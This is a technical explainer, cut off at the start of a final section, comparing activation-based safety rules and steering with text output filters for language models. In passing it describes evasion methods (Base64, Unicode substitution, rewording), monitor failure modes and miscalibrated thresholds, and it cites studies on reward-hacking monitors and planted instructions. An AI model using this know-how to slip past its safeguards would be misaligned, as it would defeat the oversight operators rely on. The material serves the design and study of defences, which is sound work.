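# Explicit safety rules on a language model's internal state, compared with filtering its output

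## What is being compared: rules on a model's internal state and filters on its text

Companies that run large language models add safeguards, which are separate components that look for and block requests or replies that break a policy. Most are output filters, which read text, usually the reply and often the prompt with it. A newer kind of safeguard reads the numbers the model computes while producing the text. A few systems of this kind let an operator write explicit rules over those numbers for when the model should refuse. A rule layer is a set of such rules, each with an action attached.

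### One request, followed through a model

Suppose a user asks a language model to write a message "from your bank" that gets the recipient to click a link and confirm account details. The software first splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens and produces a new vector for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation or hidden state.

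After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The score of token *y* is the dot product of the hidden state *h* with a stored vector *W_y*, in the notation of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The software converts the scores into probabilities, samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again. Generating a short phishing e-mail takes a few hundred repetitions of these steps.

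An output filter reads the model's text, such as "Your account is locked, click here to verify", and perhaps the prompt, but not what the layers computed. A rule layer uses the model's internal state. In each round, it takes activations from chosen layers, runs detectors for named concepts on them, and checks its rules against the results. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes these as Boolean rules over detected concepts. Its phishing rule is roughly to refuse if the model is creating content AND (directing someone to click, OR to grant something, OR to give personal information). For this message, the "creating content" detector would fire early in the draft and the "click" detector a sentence or two later, at which token the rule's condition would be met.

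*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) counts this timing as a central advantage, since activation monitors can act before any text reaches the user, while a judge model assesses only completed replies. The contrast is less sharp in practice. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool that evaluates image and video output step by step and blocks it in real time, and any provider can hold back a reply until a filter has checked it. The lasting difference is whether the safeguard reads the model's internal state or its output.

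### Terms and measures

According to Rozenfeld and colleagues, an activation in a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters is typically a list of 3,000 to 8,000 numbers. The token "account" in the bank message has one such list at every layer. Researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

The simplest pattern is a direction. To find one for "making a threat", a researcher averages the activations from threatening sentences, averages those from harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The dot product of a new activation with this vector then measures how strongly the concept is present. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) cites growing evidence that languages, emotional states, political viewpoints and refusal correspond to such directions. It also reports that hundreds of concepts looked unresponsive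 until the researchers changed the tokens and layers from which they extracted the vector, so the direction found for a concept depends partly on that choice of tokens and layers.

A probe is a small classifier that learns its weights from labelled activations. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the standard linear form, *s* = σ(*u*·*x* + *c*), where *x* is the activation, *u* and *c* are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. If *u*·*x* + *c* is 2 for the bank message, the probe's score is 0.88. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, so a high score does not establish that the model uses that information.

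A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, trained without labels, that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. People work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, trained one with 8,192 features on a small Llama model. Only 473 features were active enough to keep, and 134 of those responded to meaningful words. One feature responded to talk of crime, policing and evasion, and another to the word "here" in an opening phrase that every prompt in the dataset shared. All 134 responded to several categories of harm, so an SAE feature does not necessarily match a concept that a rule can name.

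All of these produce scores, and someone must set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The bank message above triggers the safeguard at a threshold of 0.8 but passes at 0.9.

A monitor that flags 90 of 100 phishing conversations and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones has a recall, or true positive rate, of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02. When phishing is rare, even this low false positive rate makes most flags wrong. If one conversation in a thousand is phishing, the monitor raises about 21 flags per thousand conversations, and about 20 of them are wrong.

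AUC (also AUROC) measures ranking without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than random and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A deployed safeguard always has a threshold, and AUC doesn't show how many harmless prompts it will flag at that threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound alarming, against 0.728 for the best text-only classifier tried. On OR-Bench, which other people built by a different method, the same probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Nobody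 had tuned that threshold, which accounts for some of these false positives, perhaps most of them.

### Two choices that usually arrive together

Unlike an ordinary output filter, GAVEL takes activations as input instead of text and decides by a written rule instead of a learned classifier. Systems exist for every combination of input and decision method.

OpenAI's Moderation API uses a learned classifier to judge text. People label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns from those labels. OpenAI explains that the classifier never receives the policy itself as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also uses learned classifiers, but they read the activations that Google DeepMind's Gemini computes on the user's prompt, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026)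 applies written rules to text. A language model estimates from the prompt and the reply how probable certain facts are, such as "the request is harmful" or "the reply is a refusal", and a program in the logic language ProbLog works out what the written policy implies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy as input, in plain English, but it is only loosely similar to PL-Guard because a learned model interprets the policy and gives the verdict.

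| | Learned classifier decides | Written rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads text** | Moderation API (OpenAI) | PL-Guard (Chatterji and colleagues) |
| **Reads activations** | Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | GAVEL (Rozenfeld and colleagues) |

The methods in the right-hand column still use learned models. In PL-Guard a language model supplies the facts, and in GAVEL a trained network detects the concepts. "Written rule" describes only the last step, which turns those facts or concepts into a decision.

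The table also shows why some comparisons are less conclusive than they appear. GAVEL and the Moderation API differ in both their input and how they decide, so if GAVEL does better, either difference could be the reason. Testing whether activations help requires comparing methods in the same column, and testing whether rules help requires comparing methods in the same row.

### Stopping, steering and building in

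Rule layers also differ in what happens when a rule fires. The mildest form reads the activations without changing the model's computation, and the operator replaces or cuts off the reply. Aswal and Hudelot describe this as forcing a fixed refusal, and the main GAVEL experiments test only an alert or a stop. For the user, the effect is the same as that of an output filter.

Steering goes further by changing the activations during generation. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes the basic operation as adding a direction *r* associated with refusal to the hidden state, *h*′ = *h* + λ*r*, where λ sets the strength. Applying this to every request makes the model refuse everything, so *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) applies it conditionally. One vector detects the kind of request, and if the match passes a threshold, a separate vector pushes the model towards refusing.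 Unlike stopping, steering can fail even when the condition is correctly met, because the refusal vector is imperfect and the model may still not refuse. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

The most demanding form builds the concepts into the model's architecture. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design, the concept bottleneck, as two functions in sequence, where the first maps the input to named concepts and the second predicts from those concepts alone. Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, uses a relaxed version. Madsen and colleagues insert a concept module between the layers and the final scoring step, so that each token's score is an exact sum of separate contributions. Suppressing a concept then changes something the model uses to produce its output, which a probe cannot guarantee. However, part of each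 prediction comes from a remainder outside the named concepts, which a rule about concepts does not cover. A strict bottleneck would remove this remainder, but the survey notes that it often reduces accuracy, since the model loses any information that no predefined concept covers. Either version has to be trained into the model from the start, whereas a filter can be added to an existing model.

### What proponents claim

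Rozenfeld and colleagues make the fullest case for rule layers, and it comes down to four advantages.

They use "precision" to mean few false alarms. They argue that a detector trained on a broad hate-speech dataset will also flag harmless talk about ethnic cultures, whereas a rule can require that the model is writing content AND the topic is ethnicity AND the text is threatening or hateful. A rule's precision depends heavily on how well someone writes it. For example, the phishing rule above, read literally, also covers a club newsletter that asks members to click a link to register.

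Auditability means that when a rule fires, an operator can see which rule it was and which tokens triggered it. The rules can also be checked by reading them. For example, the readable version of the phishing rule names a directive to "grant", but its formula uses the concept "Provide/Give", although GAVEL's list has a separate entry for "Grant/Approve". Anyone with the list can spot this mismatch, whereas a probe's weights can't be checked by reading them.

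The third claim is that an operator can change the policy without retraining the model or the detector. This holds for rules that combine concepts the detector already covers. A rule that uses a new concept requires new example sentences and a newly trained detector.

The last is robustness to rewording. In the conference slides for *GAVEL*, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) argue that Base64 encoding, substituted Unicode characters and plain rephrasing each defeat rules on text, and that detection should target the model's internal state, whatever the wording.

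Only the claim about rewording is specific to activations. Auditability and easy policy changes come from the written rule, and the makers of text-based systems claim them too. Chatterji and colleagues call PL-Guard's intermediate steps explicit and auditable, and OpenAI advertises that developers can revise gpt-oss-safeguard's policy without training a new classifier. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs likewise promises that users can suppress or amplify concepts without retraining. Precision could come from either the activations or the written rule.

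It is also unclear how much information the activations contain that processing the text again would not recover. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model as it processed the exchange again with altered wording, formatting or system prompt. The original activations raised AUC by at most 0.014 over the best of these substitutes. Both kinds of monitor used activations, so the experiment does not show whether activations work better than text, but most of the signal can evidently be recovered by running the model on the transcript again.

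### Why a good probe does not make a good rule

Most of the evidence on activation monitoring concerns learned probes, including the Gemini probes that Google DeepMind has deployed. This evidence does not automatically apply to rules, because a rule combines several detectors and their errors also combine. If two detectors each have 90 percent recall and miss independently, a rule that requires both to fire catches 81 percent of violations. If three detectors each fire wrongly on 2 percent of harmless cases, again independently, a rule that requires only one to fire is wrong on nearly 6 percent of those cases.

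Aswal and Hudelot measured how much results can vary with the choice of rule. They tested five rules on the same 134 SAE features, with thresholds tuned for each rule, using 250 disguised harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. Requiring every feature to fire blocked nothing. Requiring any single feature to fire blocked 93 percent of the harmful prompts, but also 91 percent of the safe ones. The best rule, which required eight features to fire on the same token, blocked 79 percent of the harmful prompts and 22 percent of the safe ones. The model was small and the SAE was at its first layer, so the differences between the rules matter more than the absolute numbers.

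Negative results about probes do not fully apply to rule layers either. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) removed or swapped the rule that detectors were supposed to apply, and accuracy stayed the same for every probe and guard model they tested. One guard flagged a company for keeping personal data for 400 days whether the rule it was given set a 90-day limit, concerned something unrelated, or was missing. A rule layer cannot fail in quite that way, because it computes its verdict from a formula, and changing the formula changes the verdict. It can still fail at the detection step before that, if the detector for "personal information" responds to something else.

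Their finding on thresholds applies more directly. A direction they fitted on several datasets still ranked cases from an unseen dataset better than chance, with a mean AUC of 0.728, but a threshold carried over from other domains produced false positive rates of 77 to 94 percent. This failure doesn't show up in AUC, but it affects a Boolean rule because each concept enters the rule as a yes or a no.

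## How output filters work and how they take written rules

Output filters also have to turn scores into decisions. The simplest filters cover a fixed list of harms. More recent ones accept a new written policy with each check, and some apply logical formulas much like those in a rule layer.

### Classifiers with a fixed list of harms

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify conversations instead of continuing them. Version 4 has 12 billion parameters. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that its input contains a list of 14 categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message from one side. The categories run from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). For the fake bank message, the output should be "unsafe" and, on a second line, "S2", the category for non-violent crimes, whose description includes fraud and scams.

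The operator can check the request and the reply separately. The first check must use only the request, but the second needs both the request and the reply, because a reply such as "Yes, mix them in equal parts" could be about paint or explosives.

The label "unsafe" is based on a numerical score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for the previous version, explains that the score is the probability of the first output token and that an operator can apply a threshold to it. OpenAI's moderation service returns its scores directly, one for each of 13 categories. In the example in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the first counts as a violation. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions, since even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful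 content. It also warns that a policy built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

A fixed list of categories suits some uses badly. Of OpenAI's 13 categories, the closest to the bank message is "illicit", which covers advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts. A finished phishing e-mail doesn't explain how to phish, so on a literal reading it falls outside the category. Llama Guard does cover fraud, but its category S6 prohibits all specialised medical, legal and financial advice, which would block much of what a health information service is meant to provide.

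Meta lets operators rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt, so the list is not entirely fixed. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on the first version, reported that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's moderation service on OpenAI's own dataset, and performed better when the prompt included a few examples.

### Checking a finished reply or one in progress

Most chat services stream their replies, showing each piece of text as the model produces it, but OpenAI returns moderation scores for a streamed reply only once the full output is available. The developer can either hold the text back until then, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately and risk having to withdraw it.

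A filter can also run repeatedly during the reply. Checking a 600-token reply every 50 tokens takes 12 checks. If each check starts from the beginning, the filter processes 3,900 reply tokens instead of 600, although it can avoid most of the extra processing by saving its earlier computations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are built to score the reply as it streams. With a slower filter, a provider can run the check alongside the conversation and intervene late. OpenAI sometimes uses Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, in this way.

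A filter that checks a reply before it is complete has less text to judge. Suppose a user asks what a bank scam looks like, and the reply opens with "Your account is locked, click here to verify" before explaining how to recognise the fraud. A filter that has only the opening could mistake this warning for phishing. A rule layer that acts in the middle of a reply has the same difficulty, unless the model's activations already reflect how the reply will continue.

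### Classifiers that read a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and short examples near the boundary. An operator could define phishing as impersonating an organisation to obtain account details, and list the club newsletter, which GAVEL's phishing rule would catch, as permitted.

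The policy can also require the model to return the identifier of the rule that the content broke and a short rationale. OpenAI now distributes a set of policies in this form as ready-made prompts, which it announced in March 2026 in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. The policy on dangerous activities permits an explanation of why a viral challenge causes injuries (rule DC0.a) but not a post that celebrates the challenge (DC1.a).

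The guide says the model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens works best. Adding more policies to the same prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version labelled 46.3 percent of cases correctly when tested on several policies at once, and the smaller one 43.6 percent. A case counts as correct only if the label is right under every policy, so even a model that is right 90 percent of the time on each of seven independent policies would score about 48 percent.

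According to the same report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and the model's written reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. The rationale is therefore useful to a human reviewer but isn't a dependable record of what produced the verdict. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in some domains to select what Safety Reasoner examines, but safety reasoning has still taken up to 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches.

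Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, does without the reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn every moderation task into a yes/no question for a model with 3 billion parameters. The input has an instruction that sets the strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The model processes all of this once and produces two raw scores, *z*_yes and *z*_no, for the tokens "yes" and "no". The safety score is

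*s* = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no)).

If *z*_yes is 2 and *z*_no is 1, *s* is 0.73, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the content counts as a violation. For the bank message, the operator could ask "Does this message impersonate an organisation to obtain account details?" and change the question later without retraining.

For this to work, the model's answer has to depend on the question as well as on how alarming the content is. Mistral used about 54.1 million training samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million synthetic text samples and 4.5 million with images. Many samples pair the same content with different questions. For example, the correct answer for a message encouraging someone to set fire to a house while people sleep is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A model that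 had only learned to recognise harmful text would get the second question wrong.

On a validation set whose categories were designed separately from the training ones, the model found 46 percent of violations when trained on public data alone. Adding the synthetic samples raised this share, called recall, to 95 percent, but lowered precision, the share of flags that are correct, from 90.8 to 75.9 percent. Averaging the weights of three versions of the model raised precision to 92 percent and lowered recall to 85.7 percent.

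Calvi and colleagues compare the finished model with gpt-oss-safeguard using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

| | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 3 billion | 20 billion |
| **Output** | Score from one token | Reasoning, then a label |
| **F1, text benchmarks** | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| **F1, separately designed categories** | 91.3% | 94.1% |
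| **F1, benchmarks with images** | 83.8% | Takes text only |

The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports that Qwen3Guard-8B reached 84.0 percent on the text benchmarks and Llama Guard 4 reached 69.1 percent. Qwen3Guard is also a fixed-category model, so taking a policy at run time gives no clear advantage on standard benchmarks, though it does allow the policy to be changed.

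Mistral ran these comparisons on its own model. For the separately designed categories, language models wrote the test examples, and 10 of the 12 broad classes had a loose counterpart in the training data. Each test also used a single question, so the results are limited evidence of how Shieldstral would handle a long policy with exceptions.

A classifier can also take a policy as input without following it, as Sadhu and colleagues found. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that an unsafe text broke, which makes "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and its reasoning version in 82 percent. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, switched in only 36 percent. Its prompt, reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026), contains a numbered list of rules and calls for a verdict of PASS or FAIL. When the whole policy was deleted,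 all three models mostly answered "safe", so their verdicts did depend on having a policy, but DynaGuard's often depended little on which rules were in it. Shieldstral's paired questions train against this kind of error, though the experiment included neither Shieldstral nor gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Logical rules over category scores

Applying the rule as a formula outside the classifier avoids this problem. The simplest version is a few lines of code. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, part of the documentation for its guardrail software, shows a hand-written rule that triggers when OpenAI's violence score exceeds 0.5. *SHIELD* (2025) assigns an action to each category (refuse, redirect to safe educational content, or proceed) and adds a priority rule for inputs that fall into more than one. For example, if an input counts as both misinformation, which calls for redirection, and hate speech,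 which calls for refusal, the system refuses.

Rules like these treat each score as a yes or a no, which discards information about borderline cases. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) keeps the probabilities. Trained classifiers first estimate how likely the text is to fall into each category and how likely it is to be unsafe overall. The system then applies direct rules, which link a category to the verdict ("self-harm" implies "unsafe"), and indirect rules, which link categories to each other ("self-harm/instructions" implies "self-harm"). Each rule has a weight that sets how strongly it counts.

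The combining step is a Markov logic network, a statistical model that considers every possible combination of true and false statements. It gives each combination the value

*F* = (probability according to the classifiers) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies).

Suppose the classifiers give the bank message a score of 0.8 for fraud but only 0.4 for being unsafe overall, and the only rule is "fraud implies unsafe", with a weight of 2. A combination that satisfies the rule has its probability multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.39. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

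| Fraud | Unsafe | Probability from scores | Rule satisfied? | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |

The final probability that the message is unsafe is the sum of *F* over the two "unsafe" rows divided by the sum over all four, or 2.95 / 4.32 = 0.68. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter now blocks a message it would have passed without the rule. If the fraud score were 0.1 instead, the result would be 0.42, close to the original 0.4. In Kang and Li's own example, the probability rises from 0.48 to 0.63.

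With positive weights, rules of this form can raise the overall score above the classifier's original estimate but never lower it. Every combination in which the text is unsafe satisfies "fraud implies unsafe", so the rule only penalises combinations in which the text is safe. GAVEL's rules are instead meant to reduce false alarms, by requiring several concepts together before the system acts. R²-Guard is therefore better evidence that rules can catch what separate classifiers miss than that they reduce false alarms.

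Kang and Li's most informative comparison is between R²-Guard and a system that uses the same category classifiers but takes the highest score. Both systems read text and start from the same scores, so the difference in their results comes from how they combine those scores. Averaged over six datasets, R²-Guard's area under the precision-recall curve (a threshold-free measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.869, against 0.816 for the highest-score method. This supports R²-Guard's way of combining scores, but taking the maximum is a weak alternative, and a small learned model on top of the same scores might have gained as much.

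The gap was wider against jailbreaks. With a threshold of 0.5, R²-Guard detected 98.7 percent of harmful prompts on average under the attacks in the main comparison, and the highest-score method detected 74.7 percent. Every prompt in that test was harmful, so the test didn't measure how many harmless prompts the same threshold would block. Two other attacks that rewrote the prompts lowered R²-Guard's detection rate further, partly because some rewritten prompts, such as one about grabbing a water gun, had become less harmful.

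Considering every combination becomes slow as the list of categories grows. Thirteen categories and one overall verdict make 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations. Kang and Li therefore group related categories and process one group at a time, which cuts the reasoning step to 6 percent of its original time with about the same accuracy. People still have to write the rules, and each new category needs its own classifier, much as a new concept in GAVEL needs a new detector.

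### Rules over an agent's actions

Some language models work as agents that run commands, edit files or control devices. A filter can check the record of these actions, which is more definite than prose. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds rules from predicates, which are small programs that return true or false for one event. An example rule blocks a command if it is destructive AND does NOT target a temporary file. The rule doesn't need a learned classifier to recognise a concept, because a predicate can look for commands such as "rm -rf", which deletes files without asking.

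Rules written by experts tend to be too strict or too loose, and they become outdated as an agent gains new tools. AutoSpec revises them using past sessions that people have marked safe or unsafe. It collects the sessions that the current rules misclassify and looks for predicates that separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. It then tries small edits, such as adding an exception for temporary files, and keeps the best edit if it improves the score. The revised rules are still readable formulas.

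On 291 sessions, the revised rules reached an F1 of 0.98 for agents that run code and 0.93 for agents that act in physical environments. The procedure selects edits by their score on labelled sessions, which tends to raise the results on those sessions, but Ma and colleagues also report that the rules generalise to unseen tasks. Each rule applies to one event at a time. Reading a password file and then calling an outside service may each be harmless alone but leak data together, and a rule can catch this only if one of its predicates accounts for the earlier step.

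### What text filters gain and what they miss

All of these filters can apply written, editable rules without access to activations. A rule layer on activations is therefore justified only if it improves detection, uses less compute or gives earlier warning.

Text filters also work with any model. A company that builds on a closed model through an online interface usually receives only text, not activations, so it can add Llama Guard but not GAVEL. The company can keep the same filter when it changes models, whereas a concept detector depends on the activations of the model it was trained on. The written policy can also be reused with another classifier model. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for confidential data, gives one unchanged policy file to four classifier models, including Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku 4.5.

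A text filter has access only to the request and the model's output. If the model recognises a request as fraud but still writes an innocent-looking message, the filter cannot detect that recognition. The filter may also fail to interpret text that the model can interpret, such as a request in an unusual code. There are also proven limits on what an external filter can catch when it has much less computing power than the model.

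*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to a guard model's input can change its verdict on the same content. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, the rate of changed verdicts fell by only about 0.5 percent for user inputs and 1.5 percent for model outputs. Activation detectors may have the same problem, because retrieved documents also affect the guarded model's activations.

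## Rules that alter the model's internal state

A steering safeguard edits the model's activations when its condition is met, and the remaining layers compute from the edited activations. The model still generates the reply, so the operator controls the reply only indirectly, through the edit.

### Conditional activation steering

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, comes closest to a written rule. Its condition vector *c* represents a kind of request, such as hate speech, and its refusal vector *v* pushes the model towards refusing.

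To build *v*, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. Both sides of a pair use the same instruction, so the difference in activations should reflect refusal rather than topic. *AlphaSteer* instead compares prompts the model refuses with prompts it answers. Those prompts also differ in topic, so some of that difference may end up in the refusal direction.

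For a general "harmful" condition, Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each one with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt, subtracted the overall mean, and took the direction along which the results varied most. They did this separately for every layer. During generation, CAST computes

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(sim(*h*, proj_*c* *h*)) · α · *v*.

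Here proj_*c* *h* is the component of the activation *h* along *c*, and sim is cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths). The function *f* is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), and let *c* = (1, 0), *v* = (0, 1), θ = 0.5 and α = 2. The part of *h* along *c* is (3, 0), and its similarity to *h* is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. This exceeds the threshold θ, so the rule adds α*v* and the activation becomes (3, 6). For *h* = (1, 4), the similarity is about 0.24, so the activation stays the same.

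For *h* = (−3, 4), the similarity is again 0.6, although this activation points away from *c*. The formula measures how much of the activation lies along the line through *c*, in either direction, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is present. Lee and colleagues deal with this by searching for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below) that best separate their training examples. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the search produced layer 7 and a similarity *below* 0.048. An operator would write this rule as "if the request is harmful, refuse", but the software carries it out as "if the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048, add *v*", and someone who reads only the first version cannot tell whether the second does the same thing.

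Once the condition holds, CAST adds *v* at every later step, so a single detection affects the rest of the reply. The researchers choose the strength and the layers for *v* by hand. Adding *v* makes the text incoherent if the strength is too high and has no effect if it is too low.

### Combining conditions with "or" and "not"

For "or", the function *f* checks several conditions and returns 1 if any of them holds:

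*f* = 1 if sim(*h*, proj_adult *h*) > θ_adult or sim(*h*, proj_stereotype *h*) > θ_stereotype.

Each condition has its own vector and threshold, and CAST can check each at a different layer. Adding a condition doesn't affect the vectors already in use.

To express "not", CAST reverses the comparison, so it steers the requests it previously left alone. A rule such as "if the request is not about health, refuse" can then keep a health assistant on its subject without listing every other topic. In the paper's tests, such rules also covered topics absent from the training examples, such as gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted topic was clearly distinct from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions.

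Reversing a rule's comparison, so that the model refuses when a topic is not detected, also reverses the effect of a missed detection. With a rule to refuse hate speech, the model answers any hateful request the detector misses, whereas with a rule to refuse everything except health questions, it refuses any health question the detector misses.

GAVEL's phishing rule also needs "and", which CAST's worked examples don't use, though CAST's function could require two similarities to exceed their thresholds together. A larger difference is that CAST's condition vectors represent categories of request, whereas GAVEL's concepts, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements, describe parts of what the model is doing, such as creating content or directing someone to click.

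Rules can also remove refusals by subtracting *v* for a chosen category. Lee and colleagues found that combining rules that add refusals with rules that remove them can weaken the intended refusals. One possible reason is that the edits cancel when a request meets both a rule that adds 2*v* and a rule that subtracts 2*v*. The text-based system SHIELD settles such conflicts with a written order of priority, and steering rules would need something similar.

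### A boundary around safe activations

CAST pushes an activation in a fixed direction. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, instead define a region of safe activations and move any activation outside it back in. They call the region the Safety Polytope, a polytope being a shape with flat faces. An activation is inside if

φ_*k* · *f* ≤ ξ_*k* for every face *k*.

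Here *f* is no longer CAST's on/off function but a list of features that a small added network, the concept encoder, computes from the activation. The vector φ_*k* sets the direction of a face and the number ξ_*k* its position. With two features and two faces, the test looks like this:

| Features (*f*₁, *f*₂) | Face 1: *f*₁ ≤ 2 | Face 2: *f*₁ + *f*₂ ≤ 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, holds | 2, holds | Safe |
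| (1, 3.5) | 1, holds | 4.5, fails | Unsafe |
| (3, 2) | 3, fails | 5, fails | Unsafe |

An activation is unsafe if it violates any one of the inequalities, so the faces work like rules joined by "or". A single face can also work like "and". If features *f*₁ and *f*₂ both range from 0 to 1, then *f*₁ + *f*₂ ≤ 1.5 fails only when both are above 0.5. So one face could, in principle, express "creating content AND asking for personal information".

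No one writes the faces, though. The method learns them from examples that people or an automatic judge have marked only as safe or unsafe. For a safe example, the main part of the training loss is

Σ_*k* max(0, κ + φ_*k* · *f* − ξ_*k*),

which is zero only if the example lies inside every face by at least the margin κ. For an unsafe example it is

max(0, κ − φ_*z* · *f* + ξ_*z*),

where *z* is the one face assigned to that example. Further terms keep the features sparse and the weights small.

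With κ = 1 and the faces above, a safe example at (1.5, 1) has a loss of 0.5 from face 1, because it is only 0.5 inside that face, and none from face 2. Reducing that loss moves face 1 outwards. An unsafe example at (2.5, 1) that belongs to face 1 also has a loss of 0.5, and reducing it moves the face inwards. Training adjusts the faces towards the best compromise over all examples.

The procedure first assigns each unsafe example to the face it violates most. It then randomly reassigns some examples among the faces they violate, so that the examples aren't concentrated on a few faces. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that many faces rarely activated on the training data.

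The labels are also coarse. In the main experiments on attacks, every token of an unsafe reply counts as unsafe. In the fake bank message, "Dear customer" would get the same label as the request for account details.

### Moving an activation back inside

When the model produces an activation outside the polytope, the method looks for the nearest one inside:

minimise ‖*h*₀ − *h*‖₁ subject to φ_*k* · *f*(*h*) ≤ ξ_*k* for every *k*.

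Here *h*₀ is the original activation, *h* is its replacement, and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes. If the features are the activation itself, the example (3, 2) moves to (2, 2), a distance of 1, and both inequalities now hold (2 ≤ 2 and 4 ≤ 4). The model finishes computing the token from the new activation, and the method repeats the check at the next token. If an activation already satisfies the inequalities, the method leaves it unchanged.

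Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the concept encoder turns them into 16,384 features, so the software approximates the solution. Chen and colleagues run 100 small optimisation steps on a score that adds the distance moved to a penalty for violated faces. This doesn't guarantee a result inside the polytope. For two of their three models, the score also includes a term that, as printed, rewards moving further inside, so the procedure can shift an activation that was already safe.

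CAST's vector pushes specifically towards refusal, whereas the polytope method only moves the activation away from a region associated with harm. An activation inside the polytope can therefore lead to a refusal, a harmless answer or nonsense. Chen and colleagues report incoherent output under many attacks, especially from the model Ministral-8B.

The researchers worked out what the faces meant only after training. They compared each face's violations with the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers, which they had not given to the polytope. They also hid individual words to see which faces reacted. One face responded strongly to kidnapping, another mainly to sexual content and a third to bullying. These names describe one trained polytope, and another training run might divide the harms differently.

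### Constraints on sparse autoencoder features

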